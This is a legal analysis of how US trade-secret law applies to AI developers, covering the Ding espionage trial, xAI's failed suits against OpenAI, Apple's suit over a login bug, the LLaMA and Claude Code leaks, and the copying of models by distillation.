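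The government's most direct evidence on security came from a Google security manager, who testified on the second day. He said Ding had evaded Google's internal systems by copying material in a way that removed the information identifying Google as its source, according to Law360. This testimony helped prosecutors show that Google had defences an employee had to work to get around, and it made it hard to believe that Ding thought the documents were free to take. It did not address the complaint about access, since an employee can evade monitoring whether 50 people or 160,000 can open the file.

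Jurors also heard a good deal about Ding's honesty. An FBI agent testified that Ding had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice-president whom he had listed as a reference. This testimony is not strictly relevant to whether Google's measures were reasonable, but it may have made jurors less inclined to blame Google.

### The verdict and the 97 unproven secrets

On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

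To convict on the theft counts, jurors had to find beyond a reasonable doubt that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect at least some of the 105 documents, but not necessarily all of them. They were to mark on the verdict form which documents were trade secrets that Ding had stolen.

In March the defence filed a brief saying that jurors had not found 97 of 112 alleged secrets proven, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026). That would leave 15, or about 13 per cent. The figure comes from lawyers who were asking for an acquittal or a new trial, and neither the Justice Department's announcement nor Bloomberg Government's report of the verdict mentions it. The total of 112 also differs from the 105 documents that reporters counted at trial, perhaps because the lawyers counted secrets rather than documents. The claim is still plausible,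 because the judge could check it against the verdict form.

Even if the number is correct, it doesn't show that jurors thought Google's security was poor. They may have decided that some of the information was already in patents or had no value of its own, or they may not have agreed. They also took three hours for 105 documents, less than two minutes each, so perhaps they looked for enough clear examples to decide each count and then stopped.

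How much a developer can infer from the verdict depends on how many of the 15 secrets were in widely accessible documents. If only a small team could open the documents containing them, the jury might have agreed with the defence that a document open to 160,000 people isn't protected, and still convicted. If some of the 15 were widely accessible, the jury must have rejected that argument for those documents. The guilty verdict is consistent with both possibilities, but a developer would draw opposite lessons from them.

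Ding asked Chhabria to acquit him or order a new trial. In June the judge rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, and on 29 June he upheld the seven theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

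MLex's summary covers Ding's intent but does not mention Google's security. Ding had contested every count, though, and Chhabria could have upheld the theft convictions only if he thought a rational jury could find that the trade secrets were real and that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect them. His refusal to order a new trial slightly strengthens this inference, because a judge may weigh the evidence himself when deciding whether to grant a new trial, but not when deciding whether to acquit.

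### Why the judge acquitted Ding of espionage

The espionage charges failed because prosecutors could not show that Ding, when he stole the documents, meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Their failure had nothing to do with Google's security.

Before the trial, in 2025, Ding asked Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had not disclosed the secrets to one. Chhabria held that § 1831 requires neither, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*.

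Chhabria allowed the charges to go ahead mainly because of an internal Zhisuan memo about offering the company's services to public universities and local governments. He was more doubtful about prosecutors' other theories, which relied on Ding's knowledge of China's AI policies and his supposed wish to advance them. He thought Ding might have wanted only to benefit himself by taking an opportunity China was providing.

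At trial the government offered evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese state. He had cited national AI policies in a November 2023 presentation to investors. He had applied to a government-sponsored "talent" programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China reach an international level of computing power. Prosecutors also said he planned to work with two state-controlled entities on a supercomputer and custom chips.

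All of this came from the autumn and winter of 2023, and Ding had finished the main uploads by the spring of that year. At a hearing in May 2026, a prosecutor argued that it would be remarkable if no rational juror could think Ding already had in mind what he later did. Chhabria replied that it was "too great a leap" to infer Ding's earlier intent from his dealings in November, months later.

Prosecutors also relied on a later download. In December 2023, when Ding was already courting state bodies, he downloaded the stolen files from his personal cloud account to his own computer, which prosecutors argued was part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that Ding had already stolen the documents and was only moving them to a different medium. He also told prosecutors in June that they had never asked the jury to treat the download as a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of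 economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

Section 1831 also covers possessing a trade secret that one knows is stolen. Ding still had the files that autumn, so prosecutors might have been able to base the espionage case on possession. But in the superseding indictment, they dated every count to a period that ended on 17 April 2023, months before the best evidence of his intent.

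On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. He wrote that he saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding had meant to give it the secrets. He found that the evidence suggested only that, by the last months of 2023, Ding had "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

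The acquittal is fairly narrow. It leaves Chhabria's broad reading of § 1831 in place, and a thief who was negotiating with a state laboratory while he copied the files would be much more likely to be convicted. But Google could not have saved these counts with better security or logging, because prosecutors lacked evidence of Ding's state of mind in 2022 and early 2023.

### A short sentence, then sanctions

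With the espionage counts gone, Ding still faced up to ten years for each count of theft. On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution. He was fined as well, but sources disagree on the amount. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000.

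That is slightly more than the eight months Peter Kim received for taking files from Broadcom, and far less than the 15 years and 8 months Greg Chung received, whose espionage conviction stood. The defence had stressed that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. If he had stolen model weights and used them, a judge would have had a much larger loss to consider.

Separately from the prosecution, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network on 19 October. The sanctions covered Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, which had provided Zhisuan with seed money. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) identifies the four entities as an investment management company, two venture capital funds and another partnership.

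The legal basis for the sanctions was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which authorises sanctions on foreign people and organisations involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the State Department said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from such a theft on or after 5 January 2023. The Act became law on that date, so Ding's 2022 uploads came too early to count, but he kept uploading for several months afterwards.

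The official listing for the two funds, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), blocks their property under American jurisdiction and bans nearly all transactions with them, except importing goods. American banks may not lend either fund more than $10 million in a year, and Americans may not buy significant amounts of its shares or debt. The alternative names in the listing identify both as RMB funds, which deal in Chinese currency, so the measures may hurt them less than they would hurt a fund that depended on dollars.

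The government had first used the Act only that February. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), it sanctioned a Russian named Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Operation Zero, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates over trade secrets stolen from an American company.

Officials can impose sanctions on a company abroad without a trial, so, unlike a prosecution, sanctions don't expose the developer's security manager to cross-examination by defence lawyers. The sanctions also covered Ding's investors, whom prosecutors had not charged. But sanctions don't compensate the developer or recover its files, and a company with no business in the United States may be able to ignore them. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

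Both appeals were pending in October. Ding is challenging his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is challenging the acquittal. The government can appeal because the jury had already convicted him, so an appeals court could restore the verdict without a second trial. The court would have to decide whether any rational jury could have found the necessary intent on this evidence.

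The case goes to the Ninth Circuit, which also decided *Chung* and *Liew*. If Ding argues there that Google's measures were inadequate, the court could issue the first appellate ruling on how well a frontier AI company must guard its secrets. The ruling would probably favour the prosecution, judging by those two decisions.

### What the verdict shows about the legal threshold

The Ding case is good evidence that a developer can lose more than 1,000 files over a year, fail to notice for months, and still have a jury find that it had trade secrets. Google's security had to be reasonable, even though it failed to stop Ding. Jurors accepted that it was reasonable for at least part of what he took, even under the criminal standard of proof.

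It is much harder to say how little security a company can have and still keep trade secret protection. Google, one of the richest companies in the world, had guards, device checks, transfer monitoring, logs, contracts and training. The verdict means these precautions were enough for some of the documents, but a start-up with half of them can't tell from it whether it would be protected too.

Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody outside the jury room knows which precautions persuaded them. They may have thought the employment agreement was nearly sufficient, or relied on the security manager's account of how Ding avoided detection. Their verdict also doesn't bind other juries. Given the same evidence and a more sympathetic defendant, another jury might have taken the argument about 160,000 readers more seriously.

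Applying the verdict to weights takes further guesswork. Many of a company's engineers may need to read about its data centres to learn how the machines work, but very few need to download a complete set of weights. If Google had left Gemini's weights open to 160,000 people, a jury could easily find that unreasonable, given how much the weights are worth and how cheaply Google could have restricted them.

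In other respects, a case over stolen weights would be easier to prosecute. The prosecutor would have to prove one secret instead of 105 documents, and would not face patents that disclosed it or an argument about whether someone had mislabelled a cartoon. Ding took text and diagrams a little at a time, but a frontier model's weights make up an enormous file, and a developer that failed to notice such a large transfer would find it harder to explain its monitoring than Google did.

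Ding was also an insider who had signed Google's agreements and had permission to read the documents, so the trial tested how Google supervised people it trusted. The verdict offers almost no guidance on what a jury would have to judge in a hacking case, such as how quickly the company fixed known flaws and whether an intruder who got into one system could reach the weights from there.

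## Civil suits between AI companies

After Ding's conviction, the court ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution. A developer that wants more compensation, or wants to stop a rival from using what it took, has to sue. The DTSA provides civil remedies in 18 U.S.C. § 1836, but a developer that protects its weights poorly risks losing all of these remedies.

### What an owner can win

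The most urgent remedy is usually an injunction. A court can order the defendant to stop using the secret, hand over or delete its copies, and take steps to keep the secret from spreading further. It can't forbid a person to take a new job, and any conditions it puts on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows.

An owner can also claim damages for its own losses and for the defendant's gains, as long as it doesn't count the same money twice. If neither is a good measure, the court can award a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was "willful and malicious", the court can add exemplary damages of up to twice that sum to punish the defendant. Suppose a rival saves $500 million by copying a developer's weights, and the developer loses another $100 million in sales. The court could award $600 million in damages and up to $1.2 billion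 more in exemplary damages. In *Motorola v. Hytera*, a dispute over two-way radios, Motorola won $135.8 million in damages under the DTSA and the maximum exemplary damages of $271.6 million.

Someone who steals a trade secret wilfully and maliciously may also have to pay the owner's legal fees. But an employer can't collect exemplary damages or legal fees from an employee whose contract lacks the notice of whistleblower protections that the DTSA requires.

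Seizure without notice is the rarest remedy. A court can send federal marshals to take a laptop or drive before its owner knows about the case, but only if the owner would probably ignore an ordinary order and would hide or destroy the evidence if warned. The developer must also show that it is likely to prove it has a trade secret. Alder could use its access list and download logs to show this within days of discovering a theft, but Birch would probably be denied a seizure order because it left its weights in an open folder.

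The owner has three years to sue from the date it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. A developer that never reads its logs could therefore run out of time before it knows it has a claim.

### xAI stops an engineer from changing jobs

In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account (Beck Reed Riden, *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*). It quickly obtained a temporary restraining order that barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession was deleted. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

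The order is close to what any developer would want in the first weeks after a theft. It worked because xAI knew who had taken the files and Li was in California and could not ignore the court. The defence could ask why one engineer was able to copy the whole codebase to a private account, but that did not stop xAI from getting the order.

### Why xAI lost to OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025. It said that eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer, and that Li and another of them, Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other confidential material. It also pointed out that several of the leavers had dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had downloaded xAI files while they were negotiating.

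Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026 because it described what the employees did before joining OpenAI but not what OpenAI did. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the files, built them into its systems or made anyone's job depend on handing them over. In some states xAI could have argued that an engineer who moves to a very similar job would inevitably use his old employer's secrets. California courts reject that argument because it would work like a non-compete agreement, which California law makes void.

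The restraining order against Li also weakened xAI's case against OpenAI. Because Li never started work there, Lin saw no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used anything he took. Beck Reed Riden suggests that plaintiffs consider this when deciding which remedy to seek first. For a developer whose weights are on an engineer's drive, though, keeping them away from a rival is worth much more than a stronger damages claim later.

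Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence, and that Lin refused, reasoning that a company should investigate before it sues.

xAI's final version relied on a single event. While OpenAI was recruiting Li, he gave a presentation to its engineers, and xAI alleged that he disclosed techniques it had used in the later stages of training its Grok 4 model. The trade secret litigator Sarah Tishler analyses Lin's response in a post collected in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

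Lin found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that it was hearing trade secrets. xAI's argument depended on a slide marked "confidential". For that argument to work, OpenAI's engineers would have had to see or hear the word, take it to mean confidential to xAI, and realise that the material was a trade secret and not merely sensitive. But Li had promised OpenAI to keep the recruitment process confidential, so the label could have referred to that. When an innocent explanation is just as plausible, a plaintiff has to offer facts that tend to rule it out, and xAI offered none.

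She also held that even if Li disclosed secrets, OpenAI had not acquired them in the legal sense. Acquisition requires some active conduct, and a company that merely hears what a candidate chooses to tell it is a passive recipient. Asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft either, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). On 15 June Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI can't file it again. She said further attempts would be "futile", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

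The rule about passive receipt seems fair, because otherwise a job candidate who volunteered secrets could expose an innocent company to a lawsuit. But a company can still take advantage of it by listening closely and asking nothing improper. If its engineers later apply what they heard, that counts as use, but the victim may never find out. This is much harder to do with weights, because the company would have to accept an enormous file and load it onto its machines, which would be hard to call passive.

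xAI's security played no part in either dismissal. Even perfect controls on Li's laptop would not have given xAI the facts it lacked about OpenAI's conduct.

On 13 July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of OpenAI's legal fees. The DTSA allows this when an owner brings its claim in bad faith. OpenAI has to show that the claim was baseless and that xAI had a bad motive. To show that the claim was baseless, it relied on Lin's finding of passive receipt. As evidence of bad motive, it said it had written to xAI before the suit to ask for any factual basis for the claim, and that xAI sued instead of engaging. It also noted that Musk tweeted about the lawsuit before xAI had served OpenAI.

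OpenAI described the sum as conservative, since it left out several people's time and the whole investigation before the suit. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December. Bad faith may be hard to establish, because Lin let xAI try again in February and so presumably did not think the claim hopeless then. A million dollars means little to xAI, but the prospect of such a bill could well deter a start-up that suspects a theft and can't yet prove it.

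### Apple's login bug

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, less than a month after xAI lost. The case concerns secrets about phones, watches and other hardware, not AI models. It matters here because Apple had to admit in its complaint to a failure of its own security.

The other defendants are io Products, a hardware start-up that OpenAI bought, and two former Apple employees. Tang Tan is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an electrical engineer, left Apple for OpenAI on 22 January 2026. In its *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop and ignored its attempts to arrange an exit interview and confirm that he had returned his devices.

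On about 9 February, 18 days after leaving, Liu allegedly found that he could still open Apple's network storage. He told a friend who still worked at Apple, in a message that began "LOL" and called it "so funny". Apple says he downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks, including a compilation of more than a thousand pages. Many of the files carried a confidentiality label.

Apple also had to allege that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, and it described them in eleven paragraphs. It says that employees sign a confidentiality agreement and take a course every year, that only people working on a project can open its files, and that suppliers must track confidential parts, even when they throw them away. Apple also says it disables access to its network storage when an employee leaves, but three pages later it explains how a former employee got in.

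Apple tries to limit the damage by calling the flaw a "rare, previously unknown authentication bug" and saying it fixed the bug quickly. It adds in a footnote that, based on server logs, the few other users affected do not appear to have taken anything. This is very close to the reasoning in *duPont*, which excused an owner from guarding against espionage it could not have anticipated. An AI developer that lost its weights through a software flaw would probably make much the same argument.

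### What OpenAI can make of it

In August OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that Apple had shown neither "a protectable trade secret" nor a plausible case of misappropriation (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit*, 2026). In another filing on 31 August, it called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making" (Charlton, *Dispute With OpenAI Said to Be a 'Mess of Apple's Own Making'*, 2026). OpenAI also claimed that Apple had not protected its secrets well enough. A lawyer interviewed for AppleInsider's *It's not our fault if you can't keep trade secrets* (2026) expected that argument to fail.

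The lawyer is probably right, at least for now. On a motion to dismiss, a judge has to accept Apple's account, including its claim that nobody knew about the bug. Ding's conviction also showed that security measures can be reasonable even if a thief gets past them. Apple alleges that Liu coached his friend on copying files without getting into "trouble with the security team", which helps its case by suggesting that it had security measures to avoid. Matthew Kohel, a lawyer quoted in IAM's *Apple's trade secret attack on OpenAI to put onboarding hygiene* (2026), expects Apple to use the "LOL" message as evidence of malice, which could lead to exemplary damages.

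The defence will have more evidence to use at summary judgment, once it has seen Apple's records. If an engineer had reported the bug months earlier, Apple could no longer call it unknown. The laptop may help the defence even more, because Apple knew that Liu had not confirmed the return of his devices and could have blocked any missing ones at very little cost. Under Posner's approach, skipping a cheap precaution counts against the owner far more than a flaw it could not have found. OpenAI could also ask about the physical parts that Apple says its employees took to job interviews. One candidate was surprised that people could take them out of the office.

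OpenAI has since made this argument riskier for itself. On 14 October it told the court that an employee who had left Apple for OpenAI and later returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred highly confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts. It asked for time to investigate and perhaps bring counterclaims, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Apple said it had found no evidence of this. If OpenAI does bring counterclaims, it will have to prove that its own measures were reasonable, and Apple will ask how those files got out. By pressing the point about Apple's bug, OpenAI invites the court to apply a stricter standard to OpenAI's own measures.

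An arbitrator may settle part of the dispute. Liu's employment contract has an arbitration clause that exempts preliminary injunctions, so Apple asks the court only for preliminary orders on its trade secret claim against him. Any finding an arbitrator made about the bug would probably stay confidential and would not guide other companies.

### From a likely injunction to a trial date

Apple asked for a preliminary injunction on 3 August. That month it also said it had reason to believe at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

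On 13 October Judge Edward Davila granted part of Apple's request for early evidence. He ordered the defendants to respond quickly to a limited set of requests for records and allowed Apple to question three individuals and company representatives under oath, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that he also called Apple's concerns about whether evidence would be preserved "well-taken".

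At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction, though he called Apple's proposal to inspect every device that held its secrets a "huge ask". To grant the injunction, he would need to find that Apple was likely to prove it had trade secrets, or had at least raised serious questions on that point. His remark is therefore a slight sign that the bug did not trouble him much.

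The judge did not have to rule on the injunction motion, because two days later he approved an agreement between the two sides that made it moot (The Dispute Index, *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees*, 2026). The defendants promised not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information, and to preserve evidence. They also agreed to let Apple's expert inspect forensic copies of employees' devices and accounts that held such information. The agreement did not decide whether anyone took a trade secret.

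Later that month Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its employees' devices and its recruiting, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI's ongoing legal battle* (Sellers, 2026) reports that he has set the trial for 19 July 2027. OpenAI's motion to dismiss was still pending in mid-October, so the court could narrow or dismiss the case before then.

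Apple got most of what it wanted within about three months, without a court ruling on its security. An AI developer with a plausible claim and good logs might hope for the same against an American rival, but a developer whose claim looked weak from the start would have much less bargaining power.

### Proving that a rival used what it took

If Lin had let xAI's case continue, xAI would eventually have had to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. That is hard when the secret is code or a training method. The code behind a frontier model runs to millions of lines, and a useful idea can shape a rival's model without leaving a visible trace. Two labs may also arrive at the same method independently, which is legal.

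Plaintiffs in older software cases relied on indirect evidence. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive and a former hardware head of copying its code and founding a competitor, AllRide. WeRide could not inspect AllRide's code. Its expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the driving skills AllRide showed in public just ten weeks after the hardware head left WeRide. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, like WeRide but unlike most competitors, and the expert said WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar there. The court granted a preliminary injunction.

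In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), Autodesk alleged that a rival's design software had the same odd bugs as its own. Shared bugs suggest copying because programmers who write their own code usually make different mistakes. The judge let the case go ahead.

Beck Reed Riden thinks both kinds of evidence will be harder to find in AI cases. AI companies release better models all the time, so a sudden improvement proves little. WeRide's argument about speed would be especially weak today if the defendant could say that its own AI tools wrote the code in a week.

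Copied weights should be much easier to recognise. If the rival has not changed the file, its hash will match the developer's. If the rival has trained the model further, the hash will differ, but most of the weights will still be close to the originals. Independent training would not produce that resemblance. A thief could disguise the copy by rounding the weights or rearranging parts of the network, with little effect on how the model works. An expert could still detect the match in many cases, although enough retraining might hide it.

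The expert needs the rival's weights to make the comparison. An American court can order a company to produce them, much as the defendants in Apple's case must produce copies of their devices, but a company in China or a foreign intelligence agency can refuse. The developer would then have only the model's answers as evidence, and only if it could access the model. Shared quirks might suggest theft, as the shared bugs did in *Autodesk*, but they could also come from training on the developer's outputs, which raises different legal questions.

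A developer suing the person who took its weights may not need to prove that they were used, because deliberately copying a trade secret without permission is itself misappropriation. Use matters more for the amount of damages and for a claim against the company that ends up with the weights.

### More suits, but no ruling on AI security

Owners filed 1,552 trade secret cases in federal courts in 2025, about 20 per cent more than in 2024 and the most since the DTSA took effect. Beck Reed Riden, which cites these figures from the legal analytics company Lex Machina, says that AI-related cases have climbed sharply. The federal district that includes Los Angeles had the most cases, with 100. The only study to test whether California's ban on noncompete agreements explains the state's share of cases found that the link faded once it took population into account. Lawyers often give this explanation,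 since the ban leaves employers with few ways other than trade secret suits to hold on to what their engineers know.

No civil suit between AI companies appears to have been decided on whether the owner took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. xAI lost because its allegations against OpenAI were insufficient. The nearest example is *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, but that ruling concerned a ChatGPT user's own disclosures, not how a company secures its servers. Jurors did consider a frontier developer's security in Ding's criminal trial.

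Apple's trial could be the first real test of a company's secrecy measures in a civil case involving an AI developer. But jurors would judge how Apple protected its circuit board designs, and they would probably expect more from a company protecting frontier weights.

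## How leaks, open release and copying through an API affect protection

Trade secret protection lasts only while the information stays secret, so a developer that has guarded its weights well for years can still lose it quickly. The developer might publish the weights, or somebody might leak them. A rival might also copy much of what the model can do by sending it questions through an API, the interface that lets customers' software use a model on the developer's servers.

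### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that posts its weights for anyone to download can no longer call them secret, since every rival can get them lawfully. Many such releases come with a licence that forbids certain uses, but the weights still aren't secret, because anyone can accept the licence. If a user breaks it, the developer may have a contract claim but has no trade secret claim over the weights.

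The developer loses protection only for what it published and what others can readily work out from it. An expert can learn from the files how big the model is and how its layers fit together, but not which experiments failed or how the developer filtered its data. The developer can go on protecting that knowledge. An improved version that it keeps on its own servers is a separate secret.

The training data is less safe. Researchers at Stony Brook University, Carnegie Mellon and Columbia Law School trained existing models to expand plot summaries into full text. Some of the models then reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book that was not used in this training, according to Beck Reed Riden. Anyone can retrain published weights in this way, so a developer that publishes the weights of a model trained on confidential documents may be giving away parts of those documents.

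Publication doesn't excuse an earlier theft. If a rival stole weights in March and the developer published them in June, the rival still took a trade secret. A court would probably limit the damages to the value of three months' head start.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried to share its LLaMA models without publishing them. On 24 February 2023 it offered them to researchers who asked for access and accepted a noncommercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users pass pieces of a file directly to each other, so there is no central copy to remove.

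Sharing a secret with a limited group under a duty of confidence doesn't end protection, as Rockwell's dealings with its machine shops showed. Meta would have had to prove that the researchers it approved owed such a duty, and a promise not to use a model commercially isn't a promise to keep it secret. It would also have had to defend its choice of recipients. In June 2023 the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the release's "seemingly minimal protections". They told him Meta should have known that the model would spread widely. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and what safeguards it had used to stop the files getting out, and a defence lawyer would have asked similar questions.

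Meta doesn't appear to have brought a trade secret case, so no court answered those questions. Instead, Meta (2023) sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice dated 20 March. Meta claimed to own the copyright or other exclusive rights in LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove a repository that helped people download it. The notice did not mention trade secrets, although Meta reserved its other rights. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories.

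This was a sensible choice because American copyright law has a procedure that encourages websites to remove material quickly when an owner complains, and trade secret law has nothing similar. A developer therefore has a practical reason to claim copyright in its weights, even though the claim might fail in court and takedown requests didn't stop LLaMA's weights from spreading.

### When a leaked file stops being secret

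In both systems, whether a leaked file is still secret depends on whether competitors generally know the information or can readily get it, so a file doesn't lose protection as soon as someone posts it without permission. It may still qualify as secret after an hour on an obscure website, but almost certainly won't once it is on thousands of computers.

In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court reversed an order against a man who had reposted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that a secret can survive an online posting that is brief or obscure enough, but people had copied this program so fast and so widely that the secret was probably gone.

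Liability therefore depends on when each person got the file and what they knew:

- The person who leaked the weights remains liable, because the weights were still secret when he disclosed them. He is unlikely to have hundreds of millions of dollars to pay in damages.
- A company that downloads the file early, knowing or having reason to know that someone stole it, is liable as well.
- Someone who downloads it months later, when every competitor has a copy, has not taken a trade secret.

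Accidental disclosure by the developer is a harder case. In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit repeated the Supreme Court's view that learning a secret through accidental disclosure is not improper, but noted that a person can be liable for using a secret he knows he got "by accident or mistake". The case arose under Florida law, and the DTSA has a similar rule. Both laws protect someone who had materially changed his position before he knew this, for example by building a product around the information.

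This is one reason why speed matters. Suppose someone posts the weights of Alder, the careful hypothetical developer, on a file-sharing site. If Alder gets them removed within hours and the site's logs show eleven downloads, it can write to all eleven people and tell them that the weights are a trade secret. They can't claim ignorance after that, and Alder can ask a court to make them delete their copies. If Alder doesn't notice the leak for three weeks, the weights may have spread too widely for such notices to help, and they may no longer be secret.

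The size of the file slows a leak a little. LLaMA's largest version has 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 130 gigabytes and take about three hours to download on a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A developer that watches for leaks could act within that time, but only if it already knows whom to call.

### Anthropic publishes its own code

Anthropic had much less time at the end of March 2026, when it accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code. It uploaded a new version to npm, a public registry where programmers share software. *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026) reports that the package included a 59.8-megabyte file that exposed 512,000 lines of code. At the same connection speed, anyone could have downloaded the file in about five seconds.

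An intern at a blockchain start-up found the file and posted the code on X. Anthropic promptly removed the package, but users had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The Innovation Attorney gives a lower figure, more than 8,100 repositories within hours, and adds that copies had spread to decentralised platforms where takedown notices could do little. Either way, Anthropic would struggle to persuade a court that the exposed code was still secret.

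*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leak did not include the weights of any Claude model. Those weights should keep their trade secret protection, because losing one secret doesn't end protection for another. A defendant in a later case about the weights could still use the leak as evidence that Anthropic handles its secrets carelessly.

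Anthropic told Nolan that the cause was "human error, not a security breach". That explanation wouldn't help much in a trade secret case, because *duPont* excuses an owner for failing to foresee a clever spy but doesn't address the owner's own mistakes. Anthropic denied a security researcher's suggestion that someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards, so the safeguards may have worked as designed and still let the file through. Claude Code's source had also leaked in a similar way in February 2025, so the risk was not new. Reasonable measures can fail, but a second failure of the same kind is harder to defend, especially if an automatic check before release would have caught it.

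### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can copy much of what a model does without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model so that the student learns to respond in a similar way. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model is disputed.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Beck Reed Riden. American companies also distill competitors' models. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was "standard practice" to use other AIs to validate one's own.

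American law expressly excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and any other lawful way of acquiring information from its definition of "improper means" (§ 1839(6)(B)). So a company may buy a competitor's machine, take it apart and use what it learns. Someone who pays for access to a chatbot and studies its answers seems to be doing much the same.

Article 3 of the Directive also makes it lawful to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is available to the public. The same applies to a product that someone lawfully possesses, if no valid duty limits what they may learn from it. A European defendant would argue that a chatbot open to everyone is available to the public and that the developer's terms of service therefore don't matter. The developer would reply that it offers access to a service and never puts the model itself on the market. The wording allows both readings.

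### The 43 million insurance quotes

The closest American precedent is the *Compulife* case. Compulife sells software that compares life insurance prices and keeps the underlying rates in an encrypted database. Anyone could get individual quotes from its public website. Some competitors used a bot to collect quotes from the site. According to Beck Reed Riden, it collected more than 43 million in four days.

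The first trial judge ruled for the competitors because every quote was public. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit held that this was a mistake, because the whole collection could be secret even though the individual quotes weren't. Someone who took enough quotes would eventually have taken the database itself. Compulife had allowed the public to look up as many quotes as a person could, but "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". The court said that using a robot "may well be" improper, and compared it to the aerial photography in *duPont*. It sent the case back for a new decision.

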